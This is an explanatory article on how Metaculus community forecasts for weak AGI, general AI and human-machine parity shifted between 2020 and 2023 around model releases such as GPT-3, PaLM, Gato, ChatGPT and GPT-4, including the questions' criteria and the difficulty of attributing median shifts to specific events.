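# How Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence moved from GPT-3 to the reasoning models, 2020 to 2026

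## The Metaculus questions and what a change in the median means

Metaculus is a public website on which people forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. Two of its questions ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, loosely a single machine with roughly a person's breadth of ability. Both opened in 2020, the year OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. Forecasters have kept revising their answers through ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the later "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a Metaculus essay on the site's method, puts the AGI forecast among the site's most cited. Some commentators also use shifts in the forecast date to judge how much a new model mattered, but whether the shifts can show this depends a good deal on the questions' detailed terms.

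Neither question has resolved, and both appear to be still open in December 2026. The weak AGI question sets the lower bar, a first "weakly general" system. A Metaculus listing from some time between mid-May and late October 2026 shows it unresolved, with a median date of 3 September 2027. The general AI question adds robotics and a harder test of conversation. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still taking forecasts after 10 November 2026, with a median of 15 April 2030. In an older series, the human-parity question, forecasters instead give the probability that machines will match human graduate students in an exam before 2040. The forecast stood at 96% in November 2025, and the question does not close until 1 January 2035.

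The wording of the questions has changed over time. In March 2023, the weak AGI question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams (the American college entrance test) in a system's training data, and Metaculus reworded the question sometime between then and February 2026. The general AI question opened in August 2020, but its current criteria mention a "circa-2021" model kit and a test dataset released in September 2020, so somebody has almost certainly edited them since. Metaculus is wary of such changes because editing an open question can hurt the scores of people who have already forecast. Its administrators mostly edit only new questions or add detail where the text had none. Still, a change in wording can shift a median without any news about AI.

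### The criteria

A user named Anthony, presumably the physicist and Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, wrote the weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020. The March 2023 text, which survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), sets four tasks for a single system. The system must pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award. It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile of human students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all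 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialist programs behind one interface. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. According to the question, every task is easy for a typical college-educated person.

The general AI question, which opened on 23 August 2020, requires only that "at least some humans" can complete each task, so its tasks are harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the criteria as they stood on 26 February 2026. A system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio and try their best to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions. It must average at least 90% on a question-and-answer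 dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built to cover many fields of expertise, and it must solve programming problems on the first attempt.

Because the general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car, the release of a new language model could reasonably move the weak AGI median and leave the general AI median roughly where it was. The new system may bring the exam and programming criteria within reach but give forecasters little evidence about robots' dexterity.

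The human-parity question is the oldest of the three. Anthony (2016) opened it as *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040* on 1 December 2016, well before GPT-3. A spin-off on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, uses the same criteria and is titled *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*. Under these criteria, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers design the questions to favour the students, and everyone has access to the internet.

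This series is of limited use as a record of how forecasters responded to model releases, because it is so close to 100%. A copy of Anthony's question saved in October 2024 already gives 98%, which leaves little room to rise, however impressive the next model is. And because the deadline is fixed at 2040, a change in the expected arrival date from, say, 2032 to 2028 would barely affect the forecast.

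Participation has grown on all three questions. The weak AGI question had 1,674 forecasters in an archived copy from August 2025, and the general AI question had 1,499 in one from February 2025.

| Question | Opened | Earlier count of forecasters | Latest count of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (no. 3479) | 18 January 2020 | 1,674 (August 2025) | about 1,800 (May to October 2026) |
| General AI (no. 5121) | 23 August 2020 | 1,499 (February 2025) | about 1,900 (November 2026) |
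| Human parity (no. 384) | 1 December 2016 | 1,386 (October 2024) | about 2,800 (November 2025) |

The human-parity count doubled in about thirteen months, which may partly reflect a change in how the site counts people.

The weak AGI question can be resolved by a public demonstration or by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The rules for the general AI question are similar. *When will the first general AI system*, a reprint of its text, lists a demonstration, a developers' statement and a committee vote as three separate routes, and whichever comes first resolves the question. For both questions, the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the day of the ruling. A panel could decide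 in 2027 that a system from 2026 had qualified. A qualifying system could therefore exist while the question is still open, so a forecaster may sensibly leave some probability on dates that have already passed.

### The pooled forecast

On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these curves into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. It leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them. The community median is the date by which the combined curve gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.

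Metaculus usually shows the median with two other dates, which mark the middle 50% range. The pooled forecast gives a 25% chance that the event comes before the earlier date and a 25% chance that it comes after the later one. In the 2026 listing, the weak AGI question had a median of 3 September 2027 and a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The general AI question had a median of 8 November 2030 and a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. Both ranges extend much further after the median than before it. For the general AI question, the earlier date is about two and a half years before the median and the later date is almost six years after it.

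This range describes the uncertainty in the combined curve, which reflects both disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. It does not mean that half of the forecasters named a date inside it. The range can also narrow or widen while the median stays the same, and readers who see only the median will miss that change.

On a yes-or-no question such as human parity, the pooled figure is the median of the individual probabilities, so a minority with extreme views has little effect on it. In the October 2024 copy, for example, the median forecast was 97.5%, while the plain average was 83.2%.

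Metaculus users state probabilities directly, rather than buying and selling shares as they would in a prediction market. They don't stake money, though some tournaments pay cash prizes. The site's forecasts have done well on questions with known outcomes. According to *Less Noise, More Truth*, events the community gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. This is a reason to take the AGI medians seriously, but the evidence is indirect because neither AGI question has an outcome yet.

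A pooled forecast can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus gives an example in its help text, with three forecasters on a yes-or-no question. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. Cedar then joins at 20%, and the forecast drops to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. On questions with well over a thousand forecasters, a single arrival hardly matters, but a famous release may well attract many newcomers at once, whose views may differ from those of existing forecasters.

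### Calendar date and remaining time

A change in the median can be measured by calendar date or by remaining time, and the two can disagree. Measuring by calendar date means comparing the medians on two days to see whether the median moved earlier or later. Remaining time is the number of years from the day the median is read to the median date.

A change in the median can be measured by calendar date or by time remaining, and the two can give different results. In a hypothetical forecast, the median is 1 June 2034 on 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2035 on 1 June 2025. The predicted date is now a year later, but the remaining time is ten years on both days. It would be accurate to report either that forecasters expected AGI later than before or that they thought it was just as far off. If the median had stayed at 1 June 2034, the predicted date would not have changed, but the remaining time would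 have fallen to nine years.

Someone planning for a particular decade needs the median's calendar date, while the time remaining until that date better shows whether forecasters feel closer to AGI than they did a year ago. Over the few days around a release, the two measures change by almost the same amount. Over a year or more, the date can move later even as the remaining time shrinks, partly because a median may drift later simply as time passes without AGI arriving.

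The same shift in the median is also a larger proportional change when the forecast date is closer. Moving the date six months earlier shortens a thirty-year forecast by less than 2%, but a three-year forecast by a sixth. When the median is already close, there are fewer months for a model release to remove, and a small shift in the date may reflect a large change of view.

Calculating the remaining time requires knowing when the median was recorded, which is often uncertain. The general AI median of 15 April 2030 comes from a page that was live in the weeks after 10 November 2026, so about 3.4 years remained. The weak AGI median of 3 September 2027 comes from a listing that could date from any time between mid-May and late October, so about ten to sixteen months remained.

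### What it means to say that a release moved the forecast

The claim that a release moved the forecast may mean only that the median changed in the release window, the days just before and after the model came out. One can check this with a dated reading from before the release and another from after it. The claim may also be causal, meaning that the median would have been different without the release. The readings alone cannot establish this, because nobody can observe what the median would have been otherwise.

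The usual way to isolate a release's effect on the median is to measure the change over a short window, so that little else has time to happen. But forecasters do not all revise on launch day, and some may wait for independent tests or try the model themselves first. A window of a few days can miss their response, while a window of several months will also include the effects of other events, possibly including the release of a rival's model. Forecasters who expected the model and its abilities may have revised before it appeared, in which case the window captures only their response to what surprised them. An unchanged median on launch day could therefore mean either that the model was unimportant or that it was important but widely expected. Event studies, which compare many releases in the same way, reduce some of these problems but do not remove them.

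Plenty of news that might move an AGI forecast doesn't involve a release. On 29 October 2025, the news links beside the weak AGI question included a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In November 2026, the "key factors" listed for the general AI question included an outside forecast, a timelines update that the AI Futures blog had published on the 10th. Users can vote on these factors. In the February 2026 copy of the page, a war between China and Taiwan had 83 votes and strong American regulation of AI companies had 50. If any of these had changed in the same week as a launch, the median would have shown only their combined effect.

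A more basic problem is that reports often quote a forecast without naming the question. A table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes to the "Metaculus community" a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 but doesn't name a question. The figure must come from the general AI question, whose median in late February 2026 was April 2033. A July 2023 headline in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, used "human-like AI" for the weak AGI question, although the article explained that Metaculus runs two forecasts and that this was the weaker one.

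Readers who compare two such reports can see a large shift when there was none. In the same week of late October 2025, the weak AGI median on Metaculus was 17 October 2027 and the general AI median was June 2033, more than five and a half years later.

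## From GPT-3 in 2020 to the large fall of 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. If a user put a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as translating a sentence or answering a trivia question, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. Much of the excitement was about how OpenAI had achieved this. The company had kept much the same design as GPT-2 and mostly made the model bigger and trained it on more text, so people could reasonably expect a still bigger one to do more.

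### The weak AGI median before and after GPT-3

GPT-3 might help with the Turing test and the pronoun puzzles in the weak AGI question, but it could not read an exam page as an image or play *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the question also required.

The median moved a long way in 2020. The Decoder puts it at 2050 early in the year, when only about 20 people had made a forecast. Readers of Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later looked up the rest of the series. One reported a low of 2032 in August 2020, and another reported 2032 again for November.

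The predicted date moved about eighteen years earlier in roughly half a year, and GPT-3 came out in the middle of that period. GPT-3 probably caused some of the change, but there is no good way to say how much. The two readings are months apart, and neither falls in the days around the announcement. With 20 forecasters, a handful of new arrivals can shift the median by a decade. By October 2021 the median was back at 2047, which is odd if GPT-3 had a lasting effect on how close forecasters thought AGI was.

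At least one researcher who published his own forecast that summer changed it much less. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) moved his 50% date for AGI from 2050 to 2045 and his 10% date from 2045 to 2035, and left his 90% date at 2070. By AGI he meant a system that matches or beats people at almost all economically valuable work. His previous forecast dated from 2015, so even the five-year shift in his 50% date reflects much more than GPT-3.

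GPT-3's effect on forecasts for the general AI question cannot be measured, because the question opened nearly three months after OpenAI announced the model. Everyone who answered could already take GPT-3 into account.

### Was AGI "50 years away" in 2020?

Accounts of the Metaculus forecasts often start with a predicted arrival date much later than any of these. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the median forecast at "50 years away as recently as 2020". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, also starts at 50 years and says that the forecasts for both the weak and the strong question fell to five. Neither gives the day of the 50-year forecast.

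The 80,000 Hours reading doesn't fit the weak AGI question, whose median was about 30 years away in early 2020 and about 12 years away by August. 80,000 Hours describes a four-part definition that includes robotics, which points to the general AI question. In that case, the reading would have to come from the last four months of 2020 and would put the median near 2070. This is possible for the first weeks, when few people had answered, but it is hard to reconcile with later reports that the general AI median rose through 2021 and stood at mid-2057 in early 2022.

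A chart in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), by the investment firm ARK Invest, may help to explain the number. It shows an average wait of 80 years before GPT-3, then 50 years. The 80 cannot come from the general AI question, which did not exist before GPT-3. According to the chart's footnote, ARK estimated part of the line from forecasts on the weaker question, and the 50 may be partly an estimate too.

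80,000 Hours also calls the figure a median in the text and a mean in a caption. The difference matters because a few very long forecasts can make the mean wait twice as long as the median. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the weak AGI curve on 8 February 2021. The median was 2036, about 15 years away, and the middle 50% range ran from 2029 to 2059, with a 10% chance that the system was more than a century away. If each slice of the curve fell on the earliest date it allows, the mean wait would be at least 21 years, with the last 10% alone contributing 10 of them. A realistic figure would be higher, because most of the probability lies later than those dates.

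We would not use the 50-year figure as a starting point. The mid-2057 forecast, about 35 years away at the time, comes from a better-documented question, although its date is also approximate.

### The drift to later dates in 2021

The weak AGI median moved from 2036 in February 2021 to 2047 in October. The general AI median seems to have also moved later that year. One commenter in the 2023 LessWrong discussion *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* described a plot of that series as rising for the whole of 2021.

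The same commenter found this puzzling. As they remembered it, 2021 had produced plenty of research in line with the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep gaining ability as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and early advocate of the idea, mocked critics who by then found it obvious and boring that bigger models did better. He pointed out that several organisations had since built their own equivalents of GPT-3. On this view, the forecasters moved their estimates in the wrong direction despite good evidence that GPT-3 was not a fluke.

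Forecasters had some reason to choose later dates, though, if GPT-3 had led them to expect a much stronger model within a year. The models that followed were mainly of the same kind, which confirmed what GPT-3 had already shown but was not evidence that the next advance was close. Colbourn, the commenter who had looked up the August 2020 low, wondered whether the median had risen because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4.

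### The fall of spring 2022

The forecasts reversed direction in 2022. Five AI systems came out in about six weeks that spring, and each did something earlier systems had not.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, published on 29 March, was a fairly small language model that beat much larger ones because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Its performance suggested that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing power. Google's PaLM followed on 4 April, with 540 billion parameters and much better results on arithmetic word problems and on explaining jokes. On 6 April OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into detailed pictures. DeepMind's Flamingo, announced on 28 April, could answer questions about images and video after seeing a few examples. Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May, was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images,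 hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

| Date | Release | Weak AGI median | General AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla | | |
| 4 April 2022 | PaLM | | |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | | |
| 12 April 2022 | | 2036 | |
| 18 April 2022 | | 2033 | |
| 21 April 2022 | | 30 January 2032 | |
| 28 April 2022 | Flamingo | | |
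| 12 May 2022 | Gato | | |
| 19 June 2022 | | 9 January 2029 | |
| July 2022 | | 21 March 2029 (3 July) | 28 June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | | 30 July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | 2040 |

The two readings for early 2022 come from a 2023 article in The Decoder, which dates them to about a year before its publication. That date can't be exact, because both medians were already far below these values by the summer of 2022. The readings must be from that spring at the latest, before most of the decline. On 12 April, Leong reported a weak AGI median of 2036 and called it six years earlier than previous estimates. This implies a previous median of about 2042, which supports the weak AGI reading.

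Six days later, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported a median of 2033 and called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. Alexander linked the drop to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla. The timing fits, but the three came out within nine days of each other, so the readings can't separate their effects. DALL-E 2 is a less obvious cause because drawing pictures is not one of the question's four tasks. If it moved the median, it presumably did so by changing people's general sense of how fast AI was improving.

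The median moved earlier again in May and June, but by less. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post that recorded the Metaculus median repeatedly, shows it on 21 April at 30 January 2032 and on 19 June at 9 January 2029. Flamingo and Gato were both announced between these readings. The evidence for Gato's influence is more direct, because one of the forecasters explained his reasoning in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post from 20 May.

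The forecaster David Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that both handled language and played games. He thought researchers might develop each ability separately and have no reason to combine them, which would leave the question open long after the abilities existed. His forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 after Gato combined the two abilities. So the eight-year revision came largely from the requirement that the system be "unified", and much less from any belief that machines had suddenly become more capable. A forecaster could have revised just as far on the weak AGI question without changing their view of when AI would transform the economy.

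The general AI median fell further in years, from mid-2057 to 2040 by 31 October, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) records the October reading, along with 2028 for weak AGI. The general AI median fluctuated between those two dates. A commenter called artifex, writing under Jotto999's post, gives 28 June 2036 for one point in July and 30 July 2043 for September, a move of seven years later in about two months with no obvious setback in AI to explain it. Measured from mid-2057, the fall was 21 years at the July reading, 14 in September and 17 at the end of October. All three falls are large, but the median was so unsteady that a five-year change around a release would mean little.

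### New evidence or new forecasters

Alexander was not sure that the new models had caused the fall. They didn't seem to him to be bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five comparable advances in the previous decade. He thought it strange that three such advances would halve the time remaining in the forecast.

Alexander also suggested a social explanation. Early that April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the risks of AI, had posted on LessWrong that he had become extremely pessimistic about humanity's survival. Many Metaculus forecasters on AI read LessWrong, and Alexander worried about an "information cascade", in which people in a small group take each other's alarm as evidence and grow more alarmed. An earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved the forecast on a related Metaculus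 question by a few percentage points.

The economist Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, pointed out that the fall might reflect new forecasters with earlier dates as well as changes of mind. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and another commenter counted about 60 arrivals in the previous few days.

By a rough calculation, newcomers alone could not easily have moved the median from 2042 to 2036. The 70 newcomers made up a fifth of the forecasters. Even if they had all put all of their probability before 2036 and nobody else had changed their forecast, the old curve would have needed to give about 38% by 2036 for the combined curve to reach 50%. A curve shaped like that of February 2021 would have given less than 30%. Recent forecasts get extra weight, so the newcomers counted for more than a fifth, which narrows the gap. Still, some existing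 forecasters probably moved their forecasts too, as Johnston did a month later.

Attention alone may have moved the median a little. On the afternoon of 19 April, the day after Alexander's post, New Savanna recorded a median of November 2032. Less than three hours later it was 14 June 2032, and by early the next morning it was 6 February 2032. None of the five systems came out that day. The nine-month change is small compared with the whole fall, but it is what one would expect if a popular blog had sent new people to the question.

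Forecasters outside this circle reacted differently to the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included "superforecasters", who have strong records on shorter-term questions. Hadshar reports that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, after all five systems had appeared. One tournament question was about a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. These requirements are harder to meet than those of the weak AGI question, but easier than those of the general AI question because they leave out the robot.

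The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI specialists in the tournament gave 2046. Metaculus users expected the harder system, which included a robot, by 2040. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which would help to explain the gap but doesn't show which group was right. The tournament's forecasts were also not wholly independent, because its teams listed the recent shift of other forecasts to earlier dates as an argument for an earlier date.

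### Whether the forecasters should have moved sooner

Yudkowsky was more critical of the fall. On 18 April he complained about watching other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus users could predict what their forecast would be in three years. On 12 May, the day of Gato's announcement, he commented on another drop of about the same size and said the evidence behind the first had not changed his own view at all.

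The complaint rests on the sound principle that someone who expects to assign AGI by 2035 a higher probability next year should assign it a higher probability now. If forecasters reliably move in one direction whenever a new model comes out, they were underestimating how good the models would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario project, agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. He argued that Gato only combined components that researchers had already published, so Metaculus forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, took Yudkowsky to mean that he had made this revision in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, while the Metaculus forecasters waited until 2022.

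Jotto999 objected that nobody can check this. Yudkowsky had not published dated probabilities on the question, and without them a remark that others are slow can seem right after any large move. Yudkowsky answered that his April remark had implied a further fall, which then happened. Because the series was so volatile, artifex did not consider this an achievement. He gave an 80% chance that the general AI median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and also expected a move of five years in the other direction. Both moves happened within months.

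Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users, starting in July 2020, to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, after the first big drop, its 81 forecasters had a median of May 2035 and a middle 50% range from May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030.

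The title doesn't distinguish weak from general AI, but June 2030 is much closer to the weak AGI median of that July. If the question was about weak AGI, its forecasters expected a later date than January 2032, which the weak AGI median had just reached. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts since the drop. Still, this somewhat supports Yudkowsky, since the people he was criticising apparently could not predict the further fall. It is only one case, and artifex's figures show that betting on a continued fall would have gone badly on the general AI question between July and September.

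### Did the break come in December 2021?

All of this assumes that the fall began in the spring, which the 2023 LessWrong discussion gives some reason to doubt. The commenter who was puzzled by 2021 saw an inverted V in the general AI series, peaking around December 2021. They wrote that Chinchilla, Gato, PaLM, Flamingo or DALL-E 2 could have explained a turn in or after February 2022, but they could think of nothing that would explain one in December.

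Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to show which month the break came in, because some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than forecasts made in late 2021. A different interpretation of the same plot was a slow rise, one steep drop in early 2022, and then a noisy line that was roughly flat or fell gently.

The shape of the trend fitted to the forecasts greatly affects the result. A straight line through the whole series fell by 5.5 predicted years per calendar year and, if extended, put AGI's arrival on 9 October 2025. A line through the data from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and put it on 31 October 2023. The Metaculus question was still open after both dates.

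An inverted V can also put the turning point too early. If a median stays level for a long time, drops in one day and then stays level for another year, the least-squares fit of a level line joined to a falling one puts the join six months before the drop. The falling line has to start early to be low enough afterwards. The plot in the discussion ended in the spring of 2023, about a year after the April releases, so a sudden drop in April 2022 could look like a turn in late 2021 to someone who sees a V. The real series was messier, but we think this effect is a good reason not to read much into the December date.

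The weak AGI median may have started falling before April 2022. It was 2047 in October 2021 and about 2042 just before the April drop, so about five years of the fall probably came before PaLM and DALL-E 2. The median fell about eleven more years by 21 April and another three by 19 June. On these figures, most of the fall coincided with the releases of late March and early April, and a much smaller part with Flamingo and Gato. The general AI question lacks the dated readings between early 2022 and July needed to divide its fall in the same way.

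One commenter suggested that the earlier part of the fall might be due to chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Google researchers published the best-known paper on it in January 2022, and examples had circulated on Twitter before that. The technique improved the results of existing models, so if it changed forecasters' minds, it would have done so gradually as people tried it, and the effect would not be visible in any single release window.

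## ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The two releases gave forecasters different kinds of evidence. ChatGPT was a free chat interface to a model from the GPT-3 family, and people who knew how to prompt earlier models in that family could already get most of the same results. GPT-4 was a new model with much better exam scores.

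On 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Hadshar recorded medians of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. The Decoder reported medians of January 2026 and October 2031 in an article from the spring or early summer of 2023. Between these two readings, the weak AGI median moved two to three years earlier and the general AI median moved eight or nine years earlier. There are few readings from the months between.

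| Date | Release | Weak AGI median | General AI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | 2040 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | | |
| 9 December 2022 | | 30 October 2027 | |
| Winter 2022–23 (approximate) | | about 2027 | 2038 |
| 6 February 2023 | Bard | | |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | | |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, Claude 1 | | |
| 24 March 2023 | | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| Late March to 18 July 2023 | | January 2026 | October 2031 |

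The winter readings come from *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant did not understand why Metaculus users expected general AI in 2038, 11 years after weak AGI. The discussion is undated, but both figures fall between those of October and March, so January 2023 is a reasonable guess. The last row comes from an article in The Decoder that appeared between 22 March, the date of a Microsoft paper it mentions, and 18 July, the date on a repost of its text.

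### The first days after ChatGPT

The reading closest to ChatGPT's release comes from New Savanna, the blog that had followed the weak AGI median through the spring of 2022. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) gives the median on 9 December, nine days after the launch. The blogger asked whether ChatGPT had moved the median and concluded, "If so, not by much."

The earlier readings support this. On 3 July the median had been 21 March 2029, so it moved almost 17 months earlier in a little over five months. At a steady pace, it would have reached about March 2028 by 31 October, which agrees with Hadshar's figure of 2028. The median may therefore simply have continued a decline that began well before ChatGPT. A larger effect is possible, because "2028" could mean any date in that year and the median could have moved by as much as fourteen months between the two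 readings, but a steady decline also fits the figures.

Nine days is also a short time. Many people first tried ChatGPT over the following weeks, and a reading from early December would miss any forecasts they then changed. Forecasts on the human-parity question hint at a slower response. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond prices that also uses Metaculus data, reports that the probability of parity before 2040 rose steeply in the first half of 2022 and again after ChatGPT came out. By the autumn of 2023 it was consistently above 95%. The second rise could also include the effect of GPT-4.

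Comments from that week suggest why the first response was so small. On 5 December, Leong (2022) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* Peter Wildeford replied that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, with more "intentional wrangling", and that the main novelty was an easier interface. Leong hadn't changed his own date much either, since he had seen other language models, but he said an early arrival of AGI now felt "a lot more real". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller kept roughly the same date for AGI but expected narrower systems to disrupt society sooner, starting with homework and exams.

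A commenter, ThomasW, pointed out that OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, an improved GPT-3 model, about a week before ChatGPT. He had tested it on trivia questions and found it slightly better than the previous version. He thought people might reasonably count the two releases as one, but others in the thread were unsure whether ChatGPT ran on that model.

Matthew Barnett thought the easier interface mattered. A reader of *Updating my AI timelines* asked him whether ChatGPT was real progress or only a way of finding abilities that skilled users could already draw out of GPT-3. Barnett answered that ChatGPT had shown him GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought, even though he had used GPT-3 before.

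The reader's objection and Barnett's answer are compatible. A forecaster who underrated GPT-3 in November had good reason to revise their forecast in December, even if no machine had become more capable in between. Wildeford had less reason to, because he already knew what the model could do. ChatGPT's effect on the median therefore depended on how many Metaculus forecasters had been following language models closely. Many probably had, which would help explain why ChatGPT hardly moved the forecast at first, even though it astonished the public.

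### GPT-4 and the medians of 24 March

The next dated readings are from 24 March, ten days after GPT-4's release, when Leong posted a short note, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He reported that weak AGI was "a little over two years" away and general AI about ten, which implies medians of roughly mid-2025 and 2033.

This change was much bigger than the one in December. In the fifteen weeks from 9 December, the weak AGI median moved more than two years earlier, and the remaining time fell from 4.9 years to a little over two. The general AI median was about five years earlier than its winter reading, which shortened the remaining time by about a third. The remaining time fell by a larger proportion for weak AGI, as one would expect if the news was mostly about language models rather than robots.

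GPT-4's results were relevant to two of the weak AGI question's four tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, where the question required the 75th. GPT-3.5 had scored 590. On WinoGrande, a pronoun test that the question mentions as an example, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, just short of the required 90%. GPT-4 could also accept images, which the question required for the exam pages, but OpenAI did not offer this feature to the public at launch.

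None of this settled the question. The newsletter *AI #4* quoted OpenAI as saying that it had not trained the model specifically for the exams, but that a minority of the problems had appeared in its training data. The Metaculus question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, so a panel would have wanted more detail about what the data contained. OpenAI also wrote that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be "subtle" in casual conversation and became clear only on harder tasks. If so, GPT-4 came much closer to passing the exam requirement but may have made less progress on the Turing test. *Montezuma's Revenge* remained a separate problem.

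The larger drop came between 9 December and 24 March, and GPT-4 came out near the end of that period. GPT-4 is the most likely main cause because its results closely matched the question's criteria. But there is no reading from the first half of March, so some or even most of the drop could have happened before the release.

There are two reasons to take this possibility seriously. Forecasters had the whole winter to try ChatGPT, and some of them may have revised slowly. There were also signs that GPT-4 was coming. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by a Manifold employee, reports that in February, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, traders on the play-money site raised their estimates of an early launch. Many correctly suspected that the chatbot was already running on GPT-4, though a market on that question stayed at 50–60%. On 9 March the chief technology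 officer of Microsoft Germany said at an event that GPT-4 was about to come out, and estimates of an early launch jumped again. The public had been talking to a version of GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

The general AI figures need more caution. That median had moved seven years later between July and September 2022 without an obvious cause, so a five-year change over the winter is within its normal range. In July 2022 it had been as early as June 2036, only about three years later than the March reading. One commenter read the LessWrong plot as a steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line, which would leave no distinct step for either ChatGPT or GPT-4. However, the median did not move later again afterwards, as it had in September, and the next reading was earlier still, at October 2031.

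The weak AGI median moved the other way, from about mid-2025 to January 2026. The difference of a few months could come from Leong's rounding. Forecasters may also have revised their estimates after using GPT-4 or in response to OpenAI's plans. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a post on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that a Manifold forecast had just dropped after Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". Forecasters who expected weak AGI in 2025 were probably counting on GPT-5 or a similar model.

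### The other news of February and March

Other companies also announced or released language models while the medians were falling. Google announced Bard, a rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) notes that somebody leaked LLaMA's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on 3 March, after which anyone could run it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude 1 on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi treat the two releases as a single event because their effects can't be separated in daily data.

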